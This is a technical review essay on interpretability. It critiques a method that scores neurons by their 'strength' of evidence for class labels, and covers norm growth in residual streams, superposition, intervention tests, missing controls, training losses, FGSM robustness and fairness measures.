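3. They recorded all 896 coordinates after each layer, at the last token of the prompt.
4. A standard program for scoring sentiment ranked the sentences, and the 25 most positive and 25 most negative became the two labels.
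5. They computed each neuron's strength for both labels.

Most of the strength was again in the later layers.

The choice of labels makes these strengths hard to compare with those for digits. Only 25 sentences count as positive, so the other 999 include many favourable reviews that the program ranked lower. Suppose half of the 1,024 sentences are favourable, and a neuron has an activation of 1 on all of these and 0 on the rest. Its strength would be 0.5 if we compared favourable reviews with unfavourable ones, but it is only 0.20 when we compare the top 25 with all the others. A neuron that responds to emphatic language, whether kind or harsh, could also have a positive strength for both labels.

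Using the last token also favours later layers. Every prompt ends with the same words, so this token starts with the same 896 numbers whatever the review, and all strengths are zero before the first layer. Information about the review can reach this position only as the layers copy it from earlier tokens. By the end of the network, this position has to produce the answer. Low strengths in the early layers therefore do not show that these layers fail to represent sentiment, since they might represent it at the words of the review.

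### Growing activations

Another possible cause is that activations in the residual stream tend to grow with depth. Researchers usually measure their size with the norm, the square root of the sum of the squared coordinates. According to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), a review of the field, the norm grows exponentially through the layers of several language models.

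Estimates of the total growth differ greatly. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports 4.3-fold growth for GPT-2 small, 1.5-fold for Gemma-2-2B and 4.4-fold for Qwen3-8B-Base across the layers it analyses. *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) reports average growth of 102-fold for GPT-2 small, 259-fold for Mistral-7B and 56-fold for Qwen3.5-2B, which has 24 layers, like the model in the sentiment experiment. The two figures for GPT-2 small differ so much that the range of layers or the choice of tokens must strongly affect the estimate.

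The growth is sometimes abrupt. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) found that in Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, the norm stays fairly stable for the first three quarters of the layers and then rises sharply. None of these measurements are from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, but they cover enough related models that its norm probably grows at least somewhat too.

This growth has little effect on the model's computation. The equations in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) show that in the Qwen2.5 family, each layer's components read the residual stream only after RMSNorm, which divides the coordinates by their typical size. RMSNorm is also applied before the final output. Doubling all the coordinates would therefore not change the next component's input, although later additions to the stream would have less effect. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*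 (2026) describes size in this kind of model as "close to free in the forward direction".

Strengths, by contrast, depend on the size of the activations. Suppose a coordinate has normally distributed activations with a standard deviation of 0.1, and its mean is 0.1 higher on positive reviews than on others. The table below shows what happens if later layers only multiply these numbers by some of the growth factors above.

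| Growth | Difference of means | Standard deviation | Strength | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| 1.5-fold | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.76 |
| 4.4-fold | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.76 |
| 56-fold | 5.6 | 5.6 | 2.8 | 0.76 |

The coordinate is equally informative in every row, but a chart of strengths would make it look unimportant in the first layer and decisive in the last.

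With only 25 sentences per label, large activations can also produce strengths where there is no relationship. If a coordinate has a standard deviation of 5.6 and is unrelated to sentiment, a few very high activations dominate its averages of e^*x*. The comparison group has 40 times as many sentences, so it usually contains the highest activations. The strength would therefore be about −1.9 on average for both positive and negative reviews.

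However, the norm can grow without coordinates varying more between inputs. A few coordinates can account for most of the norm. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with a maximum of 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. If such a coordinate had almost the same value for every prompt, that constant would cancel in the strength formula. Strength depends on how much each coordinate varies between reviews, which the norm does not measure.

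*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) examined seven models from four families, including Qwen, and found that the norm within a model varies little from prompt to prompt. Prompts differ mainly in the direction of the vector. If these differences in direction stay the same size from layer to layer, the differences in the coordinates grow in proportion to the norm, as in the table.

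Better representations and larger activations can also develop together. *The Tell-Tale Norm* reports that in the Qwen3 models, features related to reasoning become much more active in roughly the last quarter of the layers, where the norm also rises. A chart of raw strengths cannot separate the two effects, but we could separate them by computing an AUC for every coordinate, or by computing strengths after RMSNorm, from the values the next layer takes as input. Both methods need only the stored activations or another forward pass.

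### Evidence that does not depend on scale

Other studies of image classifiers support the idea that later neurons are more closely related to class labels, using measures that rescaling cannot change.

Rafegas and colleagues computed their class selectivity index for VGG-M, a network with five convolutional layers that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. They found no class-selective neurons in the shallow layers. About 5% of neurons in the third layer were quite selective, and in the fifth layer more than half had an index above 0.6. When a neuron's index is above 0.6, the 100 images that activate it most come from fewer than about 40 classes, whereas 100 random images would come from about 95.

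Colour selectivity followed the opposite trend, falling from about 40% of neurons in the first layer and 30% in the second to around 20% in deeper layers. Neurons in early layers can therefore have clear preferences that a profile over class labels would miss.

Mouton and Davel (2022), in *Exploring Layerwise Decision Making in DNNs*, studied fully connected ReLU networks that recognise MNIST digits. For each training image, they recorded only which of a layer's 100 neurons were on (activation above zero). They then trained a decision tree to identify the digit from these on/off codes. The results below are averaged over three networks with ten hidden layers.

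| Hidden layer | Different codes for 55,000 images | Yes-or-no questions in the tree | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54,739 | 4,682 | 89.6% |
| 3 | 26,357 | 184 | 97.5% |
| 5 | 900 | 14 | 97.9% |
| 10 | 196 | 9 | 97.8% |

In the first layer, almost every image has its own code, yet the codes identify the digit nine times out of ten. Identifying the digit from these codes takes thousands of questions. In the last layer, it takes only nine, the minimum for telling ten digits apart. One neuron in the last layer of such a network was on only for 0s, while several others were on for a mixture of digits.

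This is the best support for the trend in the strength profiles, because rescaling a neuron doesn't change its on/off code. It also suggests that early layers have evidence about the digit but spread it over many neurons, so each neuron has little of it on its own.

On/off states also correspond to Hornischer and Leitgeb's logical interpretation, in which a neuron represents the set of inputs on which its activation is positive. In *Neural Networks and Denotation*, Allen (2021) measured these sets in a chess network with three layers of 128 ReLU neurons, trained to predict which piece an expert would move. Most neurons were on for more than 70% of positions. The typical share of positions for which a neuron was on rose with depth, but so did the number of neurons that were never on. A proposition true of most positions is often not very informative, so deeper neurons do not always represent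 more specific propositions.

Allen also concludes that two individual neurons each represent whether White has more material. The evidence is that a simple classifier with access to either neuron had an F1-score of 0.86, the same as one with access to all 384. But White has more material in 76% of the positions, so a classifier that always answered yes would also score 0.86. The score is therefore not evidence that either neuron represents material. A strength would avoid this mistake, since it is zero for any neuron whose activation does not vary.

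### Neurons or directions?

If a network spreads the evidence for a label over many neurons, individual neurons may be the wrong thing to score. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) argues that networks do not naturally divide into their architectural parts, such as neurons or layers. One reason is superposition, the hypothesis that a network can represent more features than it has neurons if each feature is rarely active. The network would do this by giving each feature its own direction, a pattern of activations across the layer.

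Suppose two neurons represent three equally common labels with three directions at equal angles. The first neuron has an activation of 1 on label A and −0.5 on B and C. The second has 0 on A, 0.87 on B and −0.87 on C. Their strengths are:

| Label | First neuron | Second neuron | The label's own direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | −0.17 | 0.75 |
| B | −0.50 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| C | −0.50 | −0.70 | 0.75 |

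Both neurons have negative strengths for C, but a combination of their activations gives evidence in favour of C. If we add −0.5 times the first activation to −0.87 times the second, the result is 1 on C and −0.5 on the other labels. This combination has a strength of 0.75 for C.

The reasons method can score such a combination because it only needs one number per input. Other methods can be applied to combinations too. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) describe neurons by their most activating examples, but note that they could use the features of a sparse autoencoder instead. They add that neurons can be redundant as well as polysemantic, and that both problems may be less severe for directions.

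Finding the right directions is difficult. Sparse autoencoders are the most popular approach, but Sharkey and colleagues list serious weaknesses. When researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with a reconstruction from 16 million features, the model predicted only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computation. The features also depend on the data used to train the autoencoder, and often no small set of them corresponds to the concept a researcher cares about. A neuron is at least a definite part of the network and does not depend on a second model.

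This defence works better for the digit classifier than for a residual stream. The ReLU in the digit classifier's hidden layer acts on each neuron separately, so replacing the neurons with arbitrary combinations would change what the network computes. In a residual stream, we can rotate the coordinates and adjust the surrounding weights without changing the model's outputs. If the evidence for positive sentiment is a difference of 4 along a single coordinate, with equal variances, that coordinate has a strength of 2. After a rotation that spreads the difference evenly over all 896 coordinates, each has a strength of at most about 0.07 in magnitude, although the model recognises sentiment just as well.

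Trained models may still use some coordinates in special ways. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) found that individual coordinates keep similar activations from one layer to the next, although nothing in the architecture makes these coordinates special. We should expect some continuity, since each layer adds to the previous total. Because of this continuity, the profiles of one coordinate in 24 layers are not 24 independent findings.

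The latest evidence against reading single coordinates comes from work on how networks represent structure, *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026). "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same words, so a network needs some way to tell them apart. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues propose that networks combine a vector for each word with a vector for its role, such as subject or object, and add up the results. In tests on small networks and seven large language models, replacing a network's representation with one built by this rule left its behaviour largely unchanged.

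Such a representation can be systematic even if no coordinate means anything by itself. If A = 1, B = 2 and C = 3, we can represent the pair CA as (3, 1) and AC as (1, 3), with one coordinate for each position. After a rotation by 45 degrees, CA becomes (2.83, −1.41) and AC becomes (2.83, 1.41). The first coordinate is the same for both pairs, and the second depends on both letters. A profile for "the first letter is C" would be harder to interpret than before, although later layers could recover both letters exactly by undoing the rotation.

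## Testing profiles by changing activations and by training

We compute a strength profile from a neuron's activations and the correct labels, so it is at most a hypothesis about how the neuron affects the network's answers. Hornischer and Leitgeb test this hypothesis by changing the activations of neurons with strong evidence for or against a label. They also train networks to have stronger profiles and check whether these networks are harder to fool and treat men and women more equally.

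### Changing the digit classifier's answer

The first two tests use the 128 neurons in the digit classifier's hidden layer. Hornischer and Leitgeb choose 20 of them by their strengths for a digit *d*, replace their activations, and let the network compute its answer from the altered layer.

- To move the answer away from *d*, they take images of *d* and the 20 neurons with the strongest evidence against *d*. They set each neuron to *m* − 3*a*, where *m* is its mean activation and *a* its current one. The test succeeds if the network answers with any other digit.
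- To move the answer to *d*, they take images of other digits and the 20 neurons with the strongest evidence for *d*, and set each neuron to *m* − 5*a*. The test succeeds only if the network answers *d*.

The first test succeeded on 100% of the images for every digit except 1. The second succeeded about 60% of the time for every digit except 3, 4 and 9.

We should compare these figures with the results we would expect from simply damaging the network. A network that answered at random would give a wrong digit 90% of the time and a chosen digit 10% of the time. A damaged network that answered 1 to every image would always pass the first test on images of the other nine digits and always fail it on images of 1. That resembles the reported pattern, although the test changes different neurons for each digit, so the altered networks need not all prefer the same answer. The second test is more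 informative, because general damage is unlikely to produce the chosen digit 60% of the time.

Removing the 20 neurons should make little difference by itself. Morcos and colleagues trained MNIST networks with 10%, 20% or 30% of the activations randomly set to zero, and found that training accuracy hardly fell until they had removed the same share of neurons. The digit classifier was trained with half of its hidden activations set to zero, and 20 neurons are 16% of the layer. The answers therefore probably change because of the new values, not because the old ones are missing.

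The new values seem to be extreme. Hornischer and Leitgeb also report the KL divergence, which measures how much the network's probabilities differ before and after the change. It was around 30 in the second test. If the network was almost certain of its original answer, a divergence of 30 means that the probability of the original digit fell to about one in ten trillion, with its logit about 30 below the highest. By comparison, when a network gives one digit a probability of 99.9% and divides the rest evenly, that digit's logit is only 9.1 above the others.

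### What the formula does to an activation

Hornischer and Leitgeb explain the formula in two parts. Setting a neuron to its mean removes its information about the image, and subtracting a multiple of *a* then points the neuron in the opposite direction. The table below gives the results for a neuron with a mean of 1.

| Current activation *a* | *m* − 3*a* | *m* − 5*a* |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −8 | −14 |
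| 1 | −2 | −4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 4 | 6 |
| −3 | 10 | 16 |

A positive activation usually becomes negative, a zero becomes the mean, and a negative activation becomes large and positive. We can rewrite the first formula as

new activation − *m*/4 = −3 × (*a* − *m*/4)

The first formula reverses the activation around a quarter of the mean and triples its distance from that point. The second reverses it around a sixth of the mean and multiplies the distance by five. Reversing the activation around the mean itself would be more natural, because a neuron with an average activation would then stay where it was. If the mean is 1, the first formula moves such a neuron from 1 to −2, and the second moves it to −4.

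Both tests should make the chosen neurons more active, because these neurons are evidence for the answer the test is meant to produce. The first formula raises an activation only if it is below *m*/4, and the second only if it is below *m*/6. Activations are often this low, since neurons that are strong evidence against a 3 tend to have low activations on 3s. But if such a neuron's activation on a particular 3 is above the threshold, the formula lowers it, which should make the answer 3 more likely.

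The results also depend on whether *a* is the value before or after the ReLU, which Hornischer and Leitgeb do not specify. If *a* is the value after the ReLU, it is never negative, so only the first three rows of the table can occur. The output layer would then receive values such as −14, which no hidden neuron can produce. If *a* is the value before the ReLU, all five rows can occur, and the ReLU would turn the negative results into zeros and pass on the large positive ones.

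The values before the ReLU fit the results better. After the ReLU, *a* cannot be negative, so *m* − 5*a* is never higher than *m*. The second test would never raise the neurons for *d* above their average activation, and it would be surprising if the network still answered *d* 60% of the time. Before the ReLU, a neuron with *m* = 1 could go from −3 to 16, which could easily change the answer. Hornischer and Leitgeb planned to publish their source code, which would show which values they used.

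Either way, the new values may lie outside the neurons' normal range. Morcos and colleagues warn that fixing a neuron at a value it rarely has is likely to reduce performance drastically. In their networks for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, setting maps to their means reduced performance more than setting them to zero.

The formula also depends on a constant that doesn't affect the profile. Suppose we add 1 to all of a hidden neuron's activations and adjust the constants in the logits so that the network's answers stay the same. The neuron's strengths don't change. But if its mean was 1, it is now 2, and the first formula sets a silent neuron, whose activation is now 1, to 2 − 3 × 1 = −1. That corresponds to −2 on the old scale, where the formula would have given 1. The same intervention would therefore have a different effect on an equivalent network.

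### Flipping the sentiment of a film review

Hornischer and Leitgeb ran a similar test on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, the small language model with 896 residual-stream coordinates per layer. They gave the model 500 film-review sentences that they had not used to compute the profiles. Each prompt contained three worked examples and an instruction to answer "a" if the sentence was positive or "b" if negative. The model classified 91.2% of the sentences correctly.

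They then changed ten coordinates after the last layer, just before the model turns the residual stream into scores for the next token:

| | Sentences correctly classified as positive | Sentences correctly classified as negative |
|---|---|---|
| Five neurons with the strongest evidence for the correct sentiment | set to *m* − 5*a* | set to *m* − 7*a* |
| Five neurons with the strongest evidence against it | set to *m* | set to *m* |
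| Answers that flipped | 97.9% | 98.6% |
| Average probability of the original answer | from 67.2% to 27.8% | from 69.1% to 2.4% |

Very few neurons were enough to change the answer, but the table does not include the probability of the new answer. If a flip only means that one letter became more probable than the other, the model could give "b" a probability of 2.4%, "a" a probability of 3%, and the rest to tokens that do not answer the question. Reporting the probabilities of both letters would show whether the model had classified the review differently or had stopped doing the task.

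The 500 sentences are also not independent tests. After the last layer, the model only normalises the coordinates and multiplies them by output weights, which are the same for every prompt. If a coordinate has a similar activation on all the sentences, the intervention moves it by a similar amount and favours the same letter each time. Ten randomly chosen coordinates, moved far enough, might therefore favour the same letter, "a" or "b", on almost every sentence. If so, about half of such choices would flip nearly all the positive answers. A success rate of 97.9% is hard to interpret until we know how often random coordinates match it.

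In these prompts, "a" always stood for positive and "b" for negative. Swapping the letters in half of them would be a simple way to check whether the neurons affect sentiment or only the choice of letter. If they affect sentiment, the intervention should favour "b" in the original prompts and "a" in the swapped ones. The neurons were at least not selected for predicting a letter, because their profiles come from different prompts, which asked for the word "positive" or "negative".

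In a final test, the model generated opinions of the film *Titanic*. To make the answers more positive, Hornischer and Leitgeb set the five neurons with the strongest evidence for positive sentiment to 2*m*. To make them more negative, they set the corresponding neurons for negative sentiment to 20*m*. In each case, they also set the five neurons with the strongest evidence against the intended sentiment to their means. Across 100 answers from each model, a sentiment-scoring program gave the altered models higher average scores for the intended sentiment.

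Multiplying the mean does not always raise an activation, because a residual-stream coordinate can have a negative mean. If the mean is −3, setting the neuron to 2*m* lowers it to −6, although the neuron is supposed to be evidence for positive sentiment. The same program scored the answers and ranked the sentences for the profiles, so any peculiarities in its sentiment scoring could affect both the choice of neurons and the result.

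### The missing controls

Hornischer and Leitgeb do not report the same interventions on random neurons or on neurons chosen by a simpler score. The tests therefore show that altering neurons with strong profiles can change a network's answers, but not that the profiles helped to find the right neurons.

For the digit classifier, the most basic control is to alter 20 randomly chosen hidden neurons, and to repeat this with many random sets. Each random set would share about three neurons with the selected set. The activations of the random neurons should change by the same amounts as those of the selected neurons, which would not happen if we applied the formula to both. A neuron needs widely spread activations to have a high strength, and the formula multiplies activations by −3 or −5, so it probably changes the selected neurons more than typical ones. If we didn't match the amounts, we could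 mistake the effect of a larger change for the effect of choosing better neurons.

Another control would score each neuron by the difference between its mean activations on *d* and on other digits. If this simpler score did as well, the exponential in the strength formula would add nothing to the test. Antverg and Belinkov's results for language models suggest that the simpler score could do well, because their ranking by average activations found neurons that the model used.

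The outgoing weights would be an even stronger baseline. If 20 neurons each have a weight to the logit of *d* that is 0.1 higher than their weights to the other logits, raising each activation by 16 would raise the logit of *d* by 32 relative to the others. That is probably enough to produce the answer *d* on almost every image, so a success rate of 60% might be rather low by comparison.

We can check the profiles in this layer without an intervention, because changing a hidden neuron's activation changes each logit by the size of that change times the neuron's outgoing weight to that logit. Each of the 128 neurons has one strength and one outgoing weight for each of the ten digits, which gives 1,280 pairs. We could subtract each neuron's average outgoing weight from its weights, since only differences between logits matter, and then calculate how well the strengths predict the weights. This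 would test every neuron on every digit, including the pairs with moderate strengths.

More realistic activations would also help. Instead of using *m* − 5*a*, we could copy the 20 activations from a real image of *d* into the network's run on an image of another digit. Each of the 20 neurons would then have a value it actually takes, although the combination with the other 108 activations could still be unusual. Hornischer and Leitgeb use multipliers of 3, 5 and 7 in different tests without explaining why. Varying the multiplier gradually and plotting the success rate would show how much the results depend on these choices.

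An intervention can change a model's answer for reasons other than the one being tested. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, give an example from neuroscience. Temporarily silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts its song at once, but after permanent damage to the same region the song recovers. The immediate effect came partly from disturbing other regions, so it did not show that the bird needs the silenced region to sing. They recommend stating what operation a component performs and predicting which quantities should change when we alter it and which should not.

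A strength profile has ten numbers, so it can be used to predict how changing a neuron's activation will affect all ten logits. Hornischer and Leitgeb test only one number at a time. Suppose a neuron has high strengths for 3 and 5 and low strengths for 1 and 8. If the profile describes the neuron's role, slightly increasing its activation should raise the logits of 3 and 5 relative to those of 1 and 8. A test of all ten logits would be much harder to pass by accident than a test of one.

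### Removing class-selective neurons

Other researchers have tested whether neurons that respond mainly to one class are important, usually by removing them. Morcos and colleagues removed one unit (a single neuron or an entire convolutional map) at a time and measured how much the network's loss on test images rose. They compared this increase with the unit's class selectivity index.

For networks trained on MNIST, ranking neurons by selectivity and by importance gave a Spearman correlation of only 0.095, on a scale from −1 to 1. Many highly selective neurons had almost no effect when removed. For CIFAR-10 the correlation was −0.428, so more selective maps tended to be less important. Most of this negative relationship came from the early layers, and in the later layers selectivity and importance were unrelated. Mutual information gave similar results, so the weak or negative relationship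 is not specific to one selectivity score.

Overall loss may hide effects on individual classes. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports that some units are important for the accuracy of particular classes. It also compares removing units with removing random directions, a control that the digit tests lack. The random directions come from a random rotation of the layer, which gives as many directions as there are units. Removing units had effects that were more concentrated on particular classes than removing random directions did, but units were only slightly more important than random directions for overall accuracy.

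Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, note that the class that loses the most accuracy when a unit is removed is not always the one for which the unit is selective, and that gains for other classes often leave overall accuracy unchanged. They also note that removing units one at a time can make an important property look useless if several units share it. For example, if two hidden neurons are exact copies, removing one may change no answers, while removing both changes many. One study found little effect of selectivity when single units were removed, but signs of a benefit when many were removed together.

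*Under the Hood of Neural Networks* (Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2020) compares three ways of identifying the neurons that matter for a class: how active they are on an image of the class, how selective they are for it, and how much removing them changes the accuracy for the class. The researchers trained the same network design on MNIST, on cursive Japanese characters and on pictures of clothes. On maps that placed neurons with similar activations close together, the three measures highlighted different groups of neurons. Removing some neurons improved the accuracy for one class of clothing.

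They judged the overlap between the groups mostly by eye, so we can't tell how strongly the measures disagree. None of these studies used strengths. But a strength combines how active a neuron is with how selective it is, and neither reliably predicted the effect of removing the neuron. Without a direct test, we therefore have little reason to assume that strengths would predict it reliably.

### Training for stronger profiles

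Hornischer and Leitgeb also use strengths to train a network. Training changes a network's weights to reduce its loss. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct class. They add a second loss that is small when each output neuron has a high strength for its own digit:

reasons loss = sum of e^(−strength of output *d* for digit *d*) over the ten digits

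We can simplify each term. A strength is half the logarithm of a ratio of two means, so minus the strength is half the logarithm of the inverted ratio. The exponential cancels the logarithm, and the factor of ½ becomes a square root:

e^(−strength) = √(mean of e^*x* on images of other digits / mean of e^*x* on images of *d*)

Here *x* is the logit of *d*, and the means cover one batch of training images. An output neuron with a strength of 0 adds 1 to the loss, one with a strength of 1 adds 0.37, and one with a strength of 3.4 adds 0.03. Training therefore concentrates on the digits whose output neurons have the weakest profiles.

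Within each digit, however, the loss concentrates on the highest logits. If a batch contains two images of a 3, with logits of 10 and 2 for that digit, the first image supplies 99.97% of the total e^*x*. The loss therefore acts almost entirely to raise the logit on the image that the network already recognises best. This concentration is more useful for images of other digits, where the loss mainly lowers the logit of 3 on the images most easily mistaken for a 3. Cross-entropy makes up for the weak training on unusual 3s, because it is largest when the correct digit has a low probability.

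Hornischer and Leitgeb also try an alternative based on the elementary reason for a digit, the vector with 1 for every image of the digit and −1 for every other image:

cosine loss = sum of (1 − cosine similarity between output *d*'s reasons vector and the elementary reason for *d*) over the ten digits

The cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Unlike a strength, it doesn't change when we double all the activations, but it does change when we add a constant. An output neuron can therefore have a high cosine similarity without being informative. For example, if its activation is −1 on every image and a tenth of the images show the digit, it has the same sign as the elementary reason on the 90% that don't show it. Its cosine similarity is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, although its strength is zero.

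Hornischer and Leitgeb compared the network trained with each loss to one that started from the same weights and trained on the same batches, but used only cross-entropy.

| | With the reasons loss | With the cosine loss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, compared with cross-entropy alone | 99.12% against 99.11% | 99.05% against 99.11% |
| Success in moving the answer to a chosen digit | 60% to 80% for every digit | well above 90% for every digit except 2 |
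| Clusters of images in the hidden layer | slightly more separate | clearly more separate |
| Accuracy under attack | higher | no improvement |

Six digits had success rates below 60% in the baseline network for the reasons loss, so both losses made it easier to change the answer through the hidden neurons. The differences in accuracy are negligible, since 0.01 percentage points is one test image out of 10,000.

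Hornischer and Leitgeb regard the higher success rates as further support for their interpretation of neurons. But the cosine loss, which does not use the strength formula, raised those rates more than the reasons loss did. Both losses also apply only to the ten output neurons, while the interventions change neurons in the hidden layer, which the losses can improve only indirectly.

Larger activations could be part of the explanation. The reasons loss usually falls when all the logits of an accurate network grow, and the KL divergence between the answers before and after the intervention almost doubled in the network trained with this loss. If the hidden activations grew too, *m* − 5*a* would push them further, and more answers could change even if the neurons' roles stayed the same. Moving the neurons in both networks by equal multiples of their standard deviations would help to separate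 the effect of larger activations from that of changed roles.

### Resistance to altered images

To see whether stronger profiles make a network harder to fool, Hornischer and Leitgeb attacked both networks with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). This attack calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the loss, and then moves every pixel by the same amount ε in the direction that increases it:

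new pixel = old pixel + ε × (sign of the gradient of the loss)

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.25 changes each pixel by a quarter of its range. The network trained with the reasons loss was more accurate at every ε they considered:

| ε | With the reasons loss | Cross-entropy alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 78.6% | 69.9% |
| 0.25 | 44.6% | 27.1% |

These differences are too large to come from the choice of test images. However, the comparison used only one pair of networks, and results might also vary widely between ordinary training runs. Repeating the comparison with several random starting points would show how much of the gain is due to the loss.

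FGSM is also a weak attack. It calculates the gradient once, at the original image, and uses it for the whole step. A network can resist this step simply because the gradient changes quickly around the image and soon points the wrong way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each, so it often succeeds where FGSM fails. Hornischer and Leitgeb do not claim to have found a new defence, and they list further attacks and comparisons with known defences as future work.

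The cosine loss complicates their explanation too. It improved the interventions and the clusters more than the reasons loss did, but it did not make the network more resistant to FGSM. If better reasons generally led to more robustness, we would expect it to. The gain in robustness may therefore come from something specific to the reasons loss, such as the pressure it puts on the most easily confused images.

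### Fairness between men and women

Researchers can also use strengths to compare how a network treats two groups. Hornischer and Leitgeb trained networks to predict whether people earn more than a threshold of $25,000 or $50,000, using 2018 census data on 22,268 people in Alabama. The ten inputs include age, occupation, education and sex. The single output neuron has a positive activation if the network predicts an income above the threshold.

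Their measure is the reasons difference:

reasons difference = (strength among men − strength among women)²

Both strengths are for the set of people the network predicts to be above the threshold. The neuron's activation is positive for everyone in this set and zero or negative for everyone else, so the strengths are always positive. They measure how far apart the network's outputs are for the two predictions, which is roughly how confident the network is within each group.

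This measure leaves out much of what people usually mean by fairness. Suppose a network predicts a high income for 60% of men and 10% of women. Its output is 2 for all of these people and −2 for everyone else. The strength is 2 in both groups, so the reasons difference is zero, even though men are six times as likely as women to get a positive prediction. The measure also ignores whether the predictions are correct.

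Hornischer and Leitgeb therefore report it alongside two standard measures. Disparate impact compares how often each group gets a positive prediction. Equality of opportunity makes the same comparison, but only among people who actually earn more than the threshold. They added the reasons difference to the usual loss and repeated the experiment 100 times.

With the $25,000 threshold, this training reduced the reasons difference, as intended, but left the network's performance otherwise unchanged. With the $50,000 threshold, the trained network and the ordinary one both had a perfect reasons difference. The trained network did better on disparate impact and equally well on the other measures. It is unclear why the training improved disparate impact, since both networks had the same reasons difference.

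### Training neurons to be less selective

If strong evidence for single classes made neurons more useful, networks should benefit from having more class-selective neurons. Leavitt and Morcos tested this by adding the average class selectivity index to the loss:

loss = cross-entropy − α × (mean selectivity)

A positive α rewards selective neurons, and a negative α penalises them. Changing selectivity during training avoids a limitation of removing neurons from a finished network, where the remaining neurons have learned to work with the removed ones. It shows whether a network needs to learn selective neurons.

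With 20 networks for each setting, the results were as follows:

| Network and images | Change in mean selectivity | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | from 0.35 to 0.22 | from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | from 0.35 to 0.12 | no significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | reduced about 2.5-fold | none |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | reduced about 20-fold | about 2% lower |
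| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | reduced 10-fold | about 1% lower |

Even the smallest tested reward for selectivity significantly reduced ResNet18's accuracy, and the largest reduced it to about 25%. Meta AI (2020) compares selective neurons to a car's exhaust, which is related to the car's speed but does not propel it.

A network could satisfy the penalty without changing the evidence its neurons give about the classes. For example, it could add a positive constant to all of a neuron's activations, which lowers the index but leaves the strengths unchanged. It could also move the selectivity from single neurons to combinations of them.

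Leavitt and Morcos checked for such tricks. They compared networks with a measure that ignores rotations and added constants, and found that the penalised networks differed more from ordinary ones than from one another. They also searched each layer for the combinations of neurons with the highest selectivity, and even these became less selective as the penalty grew. The penalty therefore seems to have changed how the networks represent classes. A neuron can still have a low selectivity index and a clear strength profile, so the results apply to strengths only indirectly.

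They also don't contradict the results for the reasons loss, because the two methods train different neurons. The reasons loss acts on the output neurons, which Leavitt and Morcos left out because a classifier's outputs have to be selective. An accurate network can have output neurons with very strong profiles and hidden neurons with weak ones, so a weak profile in a hidden layer isn't a fault that training should correct.

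Leavitt and Morcos's follow-up paper, *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (2020), is more directly relevant to the FGSM results. They tested similar networks on images with natural distortions, such as blur and noise, and on images altered by FGSM and PGD, which use the network's own gradients to fool it.

Less selective networks were more accurate on images with natural distortions. For ResNet18, average accuracy on distorted images rose from 13.5% to 17%, and accuracy improved for all 15 types of distortion. ResNet50 improved on 14 of 15 types, and ResNet20 on 14 of 19. But the less selective networks were more vulnerable to FGSM and PGD attacks. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that this is because more of their units respond consistently to changes in the input, which an attacker can exploit.

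The gain from the reasons loss fits this, since that loss strengthens each output neuron's preference for one digit and FGSM then does less damage. If the same trade-off applies to the output layer, the network with the stronger profiles would do worse on blurred or noisy digits. Hornischer and Leitgeb attacked their networks only with FGSM, so they did not test this.
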